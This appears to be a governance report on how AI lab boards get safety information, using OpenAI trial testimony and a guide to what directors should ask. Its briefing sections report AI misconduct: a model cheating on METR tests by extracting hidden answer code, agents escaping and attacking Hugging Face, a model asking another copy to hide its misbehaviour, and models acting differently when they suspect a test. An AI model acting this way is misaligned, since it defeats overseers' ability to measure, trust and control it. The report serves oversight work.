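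Models also change more often than boards meet. If a board meets every three months, a problem will arise, on average, about six weeks before the next meeting. If management finishes the papers two weeks beforehand, the average wait for a meeting whose papers can cover the problem grows to about eight weeks. By then, staff may have retrained the model, given it new tools or loosened a safeguard. Directors may also discuss "GPT-4" as if it were one model when the company and its partners are running several versions, some of which nobody has reviewed. A standing committee can meet more often, but it can still confuse versions if its papers don't say which one staff tested.

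Finally, staff who speak up can lose their standing or their jobs. Sutskever's precautions are the best evidence of this from OpenAI. He was a co-founder with a vote on the board, yet he sent his 52-page memo only to the independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo), and he used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Because Altman was a director, any message to the full board would have reached him. An engineer with no board seat would have had more to fear and no obvious person to write to.

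Staff may also keep quiet because they don't think a problem is the board's concern. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", according to AIChief, a website that reposted The Verge's account of her testimony. She knew firsthand about the dispute over the safety review, but she seems to have seen it mainly as an obstacle to her own job.

### What OpenAI's directors were told

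Much of the testimony about the board in *Musk v. Altman* came from video depositions that lawyers recorded before the trial in April and May 2026.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

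One fairly innocent explanation is that management thought the ChatGPT launch was too small to bring to the board, since OpenAI released it as a research preview built on a family of models that developers could already use. If so, the directors were relying on management to predict which products would matter, and its prediction was badly wrong.

Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it, according to the TechCrunch article *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The article reported that the model's risk was not huge, but Toner was concerned because the release had bypassed a check that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to. It is unclear when Altman found out. If he learned of it late, OpenAI had little control over its partner. If he knew and said nothing, he kept the directors from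 learning that their main safeguard had failed.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, testified that Sam Altman told her the company's legal department had decided that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Murati said she then made sure the Deployment Safety Board reviewed the model anyway, AI Directory reported.

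According to Piedmont Exedra, Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without this review and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. Toner and Murati can't both be right about whether the review took place. Murati was closer to the events, so her version is somewhat more likely. If she is right, the outcome is less alarming, but it would still be unclear what Altman had told her or the board.

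McCauley testified that the nonprofit's board existed to oversee the for-profit company beneath it, and that its main way of doing so depended on information it no longer trusted. She had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also said that Altman had misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Directors who receive false accounts of one another's views will struggle to act together, which is a different problem from not being told about a product.

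The directors took years to act on their distrust. In Fortune (2024), Toner recalled that Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident. Any one of these explanations may have been reasonable, but directors who considered the incidents separately, months apart, had little chance of noticing a pattern. This is a reason for boards to keep a running list of unanswered questions and late disclosures.

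### Altman's answer and the limits of the evidence

Altman denied being dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). When Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them, Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he attributed his November 2023 dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He also doubted that a lack of candour was the directors' full reason for the dismissal.

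OpenAI replied to Toner's podcast interview in 2024 by citing the independent review it commissioned after Altman's dismissal. The review concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. This weakens any claim that they dismissed him over a dangerous model. It does not rule out that they received unreliable information about safety, since they could have dismissed him for another reason. Zilis complained in court that the law firm that conducted the review had not told the public what really happened.

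Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats after trying to remove Altman. Murati and Sutskever had founded rival AI companies, though Sutskever also still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his legal fees. Zilis worked for Musk's company Neuralink and was the mother of four of his children. Altman had the most to lose, since he was a defendant and Musk wanted him removed from his job.

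Sutskever's memo was weaker evidence than its length suggested. He had taken most or all of its screenshots from Murati. Several of its allegations rested on her word alone, and he had not spoken to Kwon or the other people named in them. He admitted that he had thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the GPT-4 Turbo review, but his knowledge was secondhand. He now considers such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". In the memo, he suggested colleagues for the directors to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had done so.

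No court has decided who was right. The jury rejected the lawsuit because it was filed too late, and Bloomberg Law reported that the case went to appeal with its core claims untested. The best-supported point is that directors did not hear about ChatGPT in advance. Two directors with different loyalties said so under oath. Toner had said it publicly two years earlier, and OpenAI did not deny it in the reply that Meyer quoted. The evidence that Altman meant to deceive the board is more disputed, and the evidence on whether GPT-4 Turbo received its review is contradictory.

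David Schizer, Musk's paid expert witness, argued that honest reporting to the board matters more than the outcome of a safety review. He testified that the board could not accept a chief executive skipping a review and falsely saying that none was needed, even if the model proved safe. Schizer was assuming facts that Musk's side still had to prove. But his principle is sound, because a board that excuses false reports whenever the model turns out to be harmless will keep receiving them, and eventually one will concern a harmful model.

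### Authority without information

Two economic models help explain why a board with strong legal powers may have little influence, even when nobody behaves unusually badly. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as management, can choose among several projects that look alike to anyone who has not studied them. At least one project is so bad that nobody would choose at random.

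Each side can spend effort on learning which project is which. Let *E* be the chance that the board succeeds, *e* the chance that management succeeds, and *a* the chance that management's favourite project is also the board's. If the board is informed, it chooses its own favourite. If only management is informed, it proposes its favourite and the board approves, because an informed proposal is better on average than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. When a project the board favours is worth *B* and any other is worth nothing to it, the board's expected benefit, before the cost of its own effort, is:

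*E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B*

Management has real authority when the board is uninformed. Suppose that management always knows its options, that its choice fits the mission in 70% of cases, and that the board informs itself in 20%. The board is uninformed in the other 80%, and 30% of those decisions go against the mission, so 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of all decisions go against the mission unnoticed. The board catches only the remaining 6% that go against the mission, although it has the legal power to stop all of them. If the board informed itself in half of all cases, the unnoticed share would fall to 15%. If it still informed itself in only 20% but chose management whose decisions fit the mission in 85% of cases, the share would fall to 12%.

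This example assumes that the board is as likely to learn about a bad decision as a good one, which isn't true at a company that shares good news more readily. Suppose the board still learns about roughly 20% of all decisions, but 26% of the good ones and only 5% of the bad ones. If 30% of decisions are bad, then 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of all decisions are bad ones that the board misses, and only 1.5% are bad ones that it catches. A board that measures its oversight by the number of briefings it receives would see no difference between the two cases.

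Parts of the model fit an AI lab well. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency both give subordinates more real authority, and a part-time board considering a launch while a rival prepares its own is both overloaded and rushed. They also warned that close supervision discourages initiative, because managers will work less hard on proposals the board is likely to overrule. This is probably a minor worry at a lab, where revenue and competition give managers plenty of reasons to propose new products.

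The assumption that uninformed approval is better than doing nothing fits AI labs much less well. If a release has a 70% chance of being good, and a good release brings a benefit of 1, then approving it blindly is better than doing nothing only if the average harm from a bad release is below 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. The harm from an ordinary product may stay below that level. The possible harm from an AI model that could help someone cause mass casualties is far larger, so an uninformed board should withhold approval until it knows more. The theoretical model also assumes that nothing happens unless the board agrees, but OpenAI released ChatGPT without its directors knowing, so their ignorance had the same effect as approval.

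### Telling a strict board less

Aghion and Tirole treat the board's knowledge mainly as a result of its own effort. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model a board that depends on the chief executive for information. The directors both advise and monitor him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the directors also become better able to overrule him. A more independent board monitors harder, so he has more to lose by being open with it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a friendlier board.

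To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chief executive gains 10 from good advice and loses 40 if directors overrule him. With a friendly board, sharing information raises the chance of being overruled by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 4, so he shares. With a strict board, sharing raises it by 50 points, an expected loss of 20, so he keeps quiet. He stops sharing once the increase exceeds 25 points.

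Whether a chief executive shares information with the board depends on how much he wants its advice. If he can ask hundreds of researchers, he may expect little technical help from part-time directors, and then even mild supervision is enough to make him withhold information. Expert directors give more valuable advice but are also better at finding faults, so their presence could make him share more or less. Adams and Ferreira also examined systems that assign advice and monitoring to separate boards. OpenAI has two boards, but nine people sit on both, so management can't seek advice from the directors of OpenAI Group without also informing most of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

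OpenAI's history only partly supports the theory. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened, but that it wasn't feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. This suggests that the board was still fairly friendly when ChatGPT came out, and Zilis, who was a member then, considered Altman a friend. Yet the board heard nothing about the release in advance. One case can't refute a theory about tendencies, but directors should be wary if management promises to share more in return for fewer hard questions.

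In its basic form, the model also assumes that directors have no source of information besides the chief executive and that he faces no penalty for withholding it. A lab's board can change both. The staff who test an AI developer's systems know much of what the chief executive knows, and directors who can speak to them privately lose less when he stays silent. A board can also treat late disclosure as a serious offence in itself. These measures let a board be strict and still well informed, so the theory supports building other channels of information more than it supports choosing lenient directors.

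### Three failures that need different remedies

When directors discover that they missed something important, they need to know how far the information got. In one kind of failure, management knows and does not tell the board. The launch of ChatGPT is the clearest example, since Altman obviously knew about it beforehand. The motive matters when judging the person, but whether management hid the matter or thought it trivial, the board needs a written rule about what management must tell it and a source of information that does not pass through the chief executive.

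Sometimes the board is uninformed because management does not know either. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and until then even a candid chief executive could not have warned the board. Reporting rules don't help in such cases. The company needs better tests and monitoring, and outsiders to check what its staff have not. Directors should pay attention when it cuts back on people who look for problems. In late 2024, Campbell's team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI and how to reduce them, learned that OpenAI was dissolving it. She left after finding no other role there that let her continue the work.

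The board may also receive a warning and not understand it. The warning is in the board papers, perhaps as an unexplained test score on page 60, and nobody asks about it. Directors who mistake this for secrecy will demand more documents, which makes the problem worse. They need fewer pages, more time and expert staff of their own. An easy check is for a director to explain the risk in plain words to the people who ran the test, who can then correct any mistakes. Failing to understand a warning isn't the bad faith required for a legal claim over failed oversight, but the papers will show that the directors received the warning.

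One incident can involve all three failures, so the board should trace it from the beginning. It can ask who first saw a sign of the problem, when that person told a manager, and what then reached the directors. If the earliest record is in a tester's notes and no manager saw it, the information stopped below management. If the information reached an executive's inbox but not the board's papers, management withheld it or failed to recognise its importance. The board should question the people who handled the information directly because, as Sutskever found with GPT-4 Turbo, a colleague's sincere account can still omit the most important fact.

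## What the board needs to know about a frontier model

A board briefing on a frontier model should cover eight subjects: the model's dangerous abilities, how hard testers tried to draw them out, the safeguards, how the model behaves when it may know it is being tested, its use inside the company, the security of its weights, the share of AI research done by AI, and the staff and computing power the company gives to safety. On each subject, directors need the latest result, the change since last time and the main thing staff don't know.

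The briefing should begin with the exact version of the model and the cutoff date for the information. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A more recent saved version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, so a director who asked how "Mythos Preview" had done could have received either answer. The cutoff date matters because it can fall weeks before a report is published. Anthropic's report on its models' risks, published on 14 August 2026, covered events only up to 15 July.

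### Dangerous abilities and the thresholds for them

A director should ask which capability threshold the model is closest to, and whether staff can rule out that it has crossed it. "We found no evidence that it has" is a weak answer, because an easy or unfinished test also produces no evidence. OpenAI applied the stricter standard in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announcing that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stronger security rules.

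OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, instead describes four situations that call for stronger protection.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
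|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: real help for novices making known weapons. Critical: help for experts creating new ones | Significant help for people with basic technical training. Separately, replacing the rare experts whom a new weapon would require |
| Hacking | High: automating attacks or the search for usable flaws. Critical: breaking into many well-defended systems without human help | No threshold |
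| AI research done by AI | Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress |
| Models that pursue the wrong goals | Research categories only, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) | Models with enough access and ability to carry out catastrophic sabotage |
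| What follows | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | A company plan, plus recommendations for the whole industry |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ most sharply on hacking. The same hacking ability could stop work at OpenAI but cross none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has other rules, including a usage policy, but a trustee who asks only about the thresholds won't learn about the model's hacking ability.

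The consequences differ too. Anthropic separates the measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for every developer but can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This may well be true, but it leaves directors with fewer firm commitments to hold management to. OpenAI's rules also depend partly on competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

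A lab's assurance that it complies with its framework is only a start, because the framework can change. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026 and changed the definitions of two thresholds. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A director should ask whether any definition has changed since the last briefing, and whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track.

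Finally, the test has to match the threshold's wording. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking concerns "hardened" (well-defended) systems and flaws that nobody has yet discovered (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*). AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, so success there can't show that a model has reached Critical. Failure there would be little evidence about a model that is good at something else. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the lower High threshold for hacking vague, and noted that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything.

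### How hard the testers tried

A test shows only what testers managed to get out of a model. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, lists elicitation in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* among the features that companies' safety frameworks share.

It is easy to test a model's capabilities badly. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, but an attacker would routinely use both techniques.

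The most useful question directors can ask about a score is whether it was still rising when the testers stopped. In AISI's network test, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and AISI expected that a higher limit would have produced better results. Directors should also ask whether staff tested a version of the model without its training to refuse harmful requests. If a model declines to help with a weapon, testers learn that it refuses but not whether it could have helped.

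When a board asks how thoroughly a model was tested, a strong answer gives the budget, the tools, the number of days and the best result anyone outside the company has achieved with the same model. "We ran our standard suite" is a weak answer because it leaves out these details.

### Reading the scores

A board can learn very little about a model's success rate from ten attempts. If the model succeeds in three of them, a slide that reports only "30%" leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty. The usual measure of that uncertainty is a 95% interval, the range of true rates that the result leaves reasonably plausible. Here it runs from about 11% to 60% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples.

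The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a confidence interval of about 31% to 83%. That overlaps heavily with the older version's interval. If both versions had a true success rate of about 45%, a gap of at least three successes would occur by chance in about 26% of such comparisons. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second simulated network, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the older version never completed.

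Attackers can also try again. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is 44%. So a director should ask how many tries a real attacker would get before someone noticed.

A board can sometimes learn more from a model's average score than from whether it passed or failed. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The test was easier than a real attack because the model faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but the limited budget lowered its score. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the board can't assume they cancel out.

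A score can also depend on a choice that the board is never shown. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it counted the cheating.

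| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the data can't settle the question. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

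The relevant row depends on what the board is deciding. The first row is a fair guide to how much honest work a customer could hand over. For a committee worried about a model getting round its controls, the cheating is a dangerous ability, and scoring it as failure makes the model look weaker. A briefing that gave only "11 hours" would have been accurate but left out the main finding. Directors can catch such an omission by asking what the number would be under other reasonable scoring rules.

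### Safeguards and how people attacked them

If testers make 100 attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, the filter could still let through about 3% of attacks, because a filter with that failure rate would block all 100 attempts roughly one time in 20. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this rate. At a 3% failure rate, about 30,000 of a million such attempts would get through.

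A test of this size would usually miss smaller failure rates. A filter that fails once in a thousand attempts would pass with no failures nine times out of ten, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a million attempts. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, staff would need about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the trials would have to resemble real attacks, and real attackers search for methods that work and share them with each other.

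"Our red team found nothing" is a weak answer. A director should hear who attacked the safeguards, for how many hours, how much they knew about the system, and how many methods worked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company built an automated system to find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who had attacked the company's biological weapons filters for rewards between April and September 2026, and concluded that it had met its goal of at least matching the outsiders. Anthropic judged its own work, but a director can ask for both sets of findings and compare them.

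The board also needs to know what the safeguards don't cover. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company ran these exchanges without the filters for eleven months. If one exchange in a million had been dangerous (an invented rate, for scale), there would have been 133 dangerous exchanges. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and after finding it, lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Someone had to check whether the filters were on, because testing how well they worked would not have revealed the gap.

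### Behaviour when the model may know it is under test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. For example, if a model recognises 400 of 1,000 test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 12 of the other 600, the report will show misbehaviour in 1.2% of runs. The rate in real use is probably nearer 2%.

Mistaking a real environment for a test can be worse than the reverse. In one of Anthropic's security tests, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, which it was. The model "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. A model that makes this mistake may do things that no one would have predicted from its behaviour in tests.

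Directors should ask how often the model suspected it was being tested, and how its behaviour differed when it did. OpenAI has recommended that developers track this and set levels that block further progress (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). If the model rarely mentions being tested, that is only weak evidence that it rarely suspects a test, since it can do so without writing it down.

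A model that shows fewer faults is not necessarily safer. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious ones. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If incidents fall sharply, a board should ask what changed in training and whether the monitors still catch faults that staff plant.

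### Use inside the company and security of the weights

A committee that reviews only models awaiting release may never see the most capable one. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). At each briefing, the board should ask which model is the strongest anyone at the company uses today, even if only internally, what it can reach and who approved that access.

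OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). SSC members should find out which determinations actually reach the committee.

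Directors should also know how long the lab takes to notice a problem. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When OpenAI ran the records of July's attack on Hugging Face through its new monitoring, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the monitoring after studying the attack, so a new incident in September was a fairer test. The system flagged that incident within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected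 actions during training*. Anthropic took about three months to find the first of its 2026 incidents, and began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed its own.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copies them has the model without its filters or monitoring, so every other safeguard depends partly on keeping the weights secure. The board needs to know who could steal them and which attackers the company has decided not to defend against. In May 2025, Anthropic publicly excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working under pressure from a state, from the attackers covered by the security standard it was then applying. That limit may have been sensible, but a director who heard only that Anthropic "met the standard" would not have known about it.

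Anthropic recommends that the industry protect the weights of models that can automate research at roughly level 4 on a security scale from RAND, a research organisation. It also says controls should stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use. A board can ask management whether the company does this today.

### AI research done by AI, and the resources for safety

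Companies often report how much faster AI makes their researchers. Anthropic warns in its policy against treating this as the pace of progress, since doubling everyone's productivity doesn't necessarily double the results, and it bases its threshold on the results. If computing power and better methods together normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

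A director should ask how the pace compares with the company's own baseline, and how soon staff would notice if it doubled. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach its threshold and that it has been slow to recognise major acceleration in the past (UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*). The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the company's best task-based tests of AI research no longer help much, because models have reached the top of the scale. A perfect score on such a test is weak evidence that a model is still below the threshold. METR reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of this risk using a version with five passages that the public one leaves out (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Directors should ask for the full version too.

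Finally, the board needs to know how many people work on safety, how much computing power they received, and how much they had been promised. Any percentage should come with an explanation of what it is a percentage of. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, which is different from devoting 20% of the company's computing power to safety. "We've increased our investment" is a weak answer. A good briefing names the safety work that staff postponed because they lacked people or machines, which directors can understand without technical training.

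### What a director can learn from a system card

Public system cards cover some of these subjects. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A director who read this would know to ask whose judgement it was and whether anyone disagreed.

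The card didn't contain answers to those questions, and it couldn't include faults that Anthropic had yet to find, such as the missing filters on contractors' chats. Anthropic says its cards cover only some dimensions of risk, mainly what its models can do. Its Risk Reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months, add an overall judgement. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), presents its case on misaligned models as a series of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists reasons it might be wrong. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A director can go through the claims and ask which one, if false, would most weaken the conclusion.

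In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it was treating the model's reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The card gives the classification and the reason for it, but a board would need a briefing to learn how close the evidence came, what result would have settled the question, and how long staff had been using the model by the time the card was published.

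### How much expertise a board needs

A board can appoint one or two specialists. The SSC has Zico Kolter and Christiano, who said he hoped to provide expertise at a critical moment. A specialist can notice that a test is missing, which is much harder than criticising one that was reported. But no one is an expert in everything a lab does. Kolter's own concerns include agents that leak data, the security of weights, bioweapons and users' mental health (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The other directors may also stop asking questions once an expert seems satisfied.

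Trained generalists are less likely to defer in this way, and most of the questions above require arithmetic and persistence more than a doctorate. Training could use real cases, such as showing directors a slide that reads "time horizon: 11 hours" and seeing whether anyone asks about the scoring. In a broader exercise, directors could work through their company's framework using *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. However, generalists can't easily tell a good technical answer from a fluent one.

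The third option is technical staff who work for the board. The main argument for them is that directors lack time. Anthropic's August Risk Report is 186 pages long, and METR asked the company more than two dozen questions when it reviewed the February one. Directors with other full-time jobs won't read and question reports that closely every few months. Staff could, and they could also rerun a calculation or read the raw records of a failed test. But staff can become another layer that summarises bad news, so directors would still need to talk to testers themselves. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

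These options work best together, with two specialists from different fields, three or four staff, and generalists who can read a test result. A board that can choose only one should probably start with staff, because it can hire them in months without waiting for a vacant seat, and they make both specialists and generalists more useful. Without staff, a lone specialist spends most of the available hours reading.

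### A one-page recurring report

Full briefings are too long to read every month, and a short report in a fixed format makes changes easier to see. The report should show each figure beside last month's and name the person responsible for it. A board could begin with the trigger levels below and adjust them after a few months. The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's target, and the research pace figure is below Anthropic's threshold so that directors hear before the company reaches it. The other levels are starting points.

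| Item | What the report shows | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Closest threshold, best score and interval | Staff can no longer rule out a threshold |
| Elicitation | Testing budget, and best outside result | Score still rising at the limit, or outsiders do better |
| Safeguards | Hours of attack, successful methods, share of use with filters on | Any repeatable bypass, or any unapproved gap in coverage |
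| Test awareness | Share of runs in which the model suspected a test | Above 5%, or double last month's share |
| Internal use | Strongest model in use, its access, time to detect problems | Any unmonitored use of tools, or detection slower than 30 minutes |
| Weights | People with access, and serious flaws still open | Any unexplained access, or a serious flaw open for 30 days |
| AI research | Pace of progress against the baseline | 1.5 times the baseline |
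| Safety resources | Staff and computing power, promised and delivered | Below 90% of the promise for two months |

When an item crosses its trigger, it should go to the safety committee within a day. What to do about a release is a separate decision for the committee. An item left blank should also count as a trigger, because otherwise a lab could avoid reporting a bad number by not measuring it.

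Management should not be able to change a trigger or a definition without the committee's vote, and the report should mark any such change for at least three months. When measures are fixed, people may also be tempted to improve the number and neglect what it measures. For instance, a team under pressure to detect problems in 30 minutes could start timing later. Once a quarter, the board's staff should pick one figure at random and trace it to the original records.

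## Reporting lines that do not run through the chief executive

The people who fill in a monthly safety report usually work for management, so a board also needs safety information that the chief executive can't edit, delay or stop. Directors can meet privately with safety staff, protect the head of the safety team, use internal auditors, hire their own staff, receive automatic alerts and open a confidential line to employees.

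### The lines OpenAI already has

Most of OpenAI's formal reporting runs through management. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that judges a model's risks and safeguards, makes recommendations to leadership, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision and require reports from leadership.

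When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it also promised members regular technical reports on current and future models, reports on monitoring after release, and "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. Only the engagement with representatives could easily bypass the chief executive, and its value depends on who chooses them and whether an executive sits in.

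The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, also has access to OpenAI Group's board meetings, which lets him compare what the Group's directors hear with what the committee hears. Management prepares those meetings too, so they aren't an independent source. But if the directors hear that a model is ready while the testers tell the committee that two tests are unfinished, he can notice the difference.

### Private sessions with safety staff

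The easiest channel to set up is a private session between directors and the heads of safety and security, without the chief executive or anyone else from management. It should take place at every committee meeting, even when there is little to report, because if sessions happen only on request, requesting one looks like an accusation. Directors can ask which recent decision the staff disagreed with, and what they requested but didn't get.

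The committee should sometimes invite more junior staff, since a head of safety is also a manager who has to support launches. It should also invite people by the work they do, such as "whoever ran the evaluations", and not by their team's name, so that a standing invitation still applies after a reorganisation. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

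### A safety officer the chief executive can't dismiss

A head of safety whose job depends on the chief executive may hesitate to contradict him in front of the board. An AI developer could copy the EU's 2013 directive on bank supervision, which requires a bank to get prior approval from the board in its supervisory role before removing its head of risk management, and to give the head of risk direct access to that board. A lab's board would also need to protect the head of safety's pay, budget and duties, because the chief executive could take away the safety team without dismissing its head.

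The officer also needs some distance from the work under review. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and the company planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Combining the jobs could help safety staff influence research early. But the executive running the research would then also be responsible for warning the board when it moves too fast.

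The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) recommends separating the two. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed this voluntary code, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter divides responsibility for the gravest risks into four jobs:

- **Oversight** of how the company assesses and reduces risk, by a board committee or another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks, by the executives whose research and products create them.
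- **Support and monitoring**, by an executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance**, meaning checks on whether the whole system works, by someone such as a head of internal audit.

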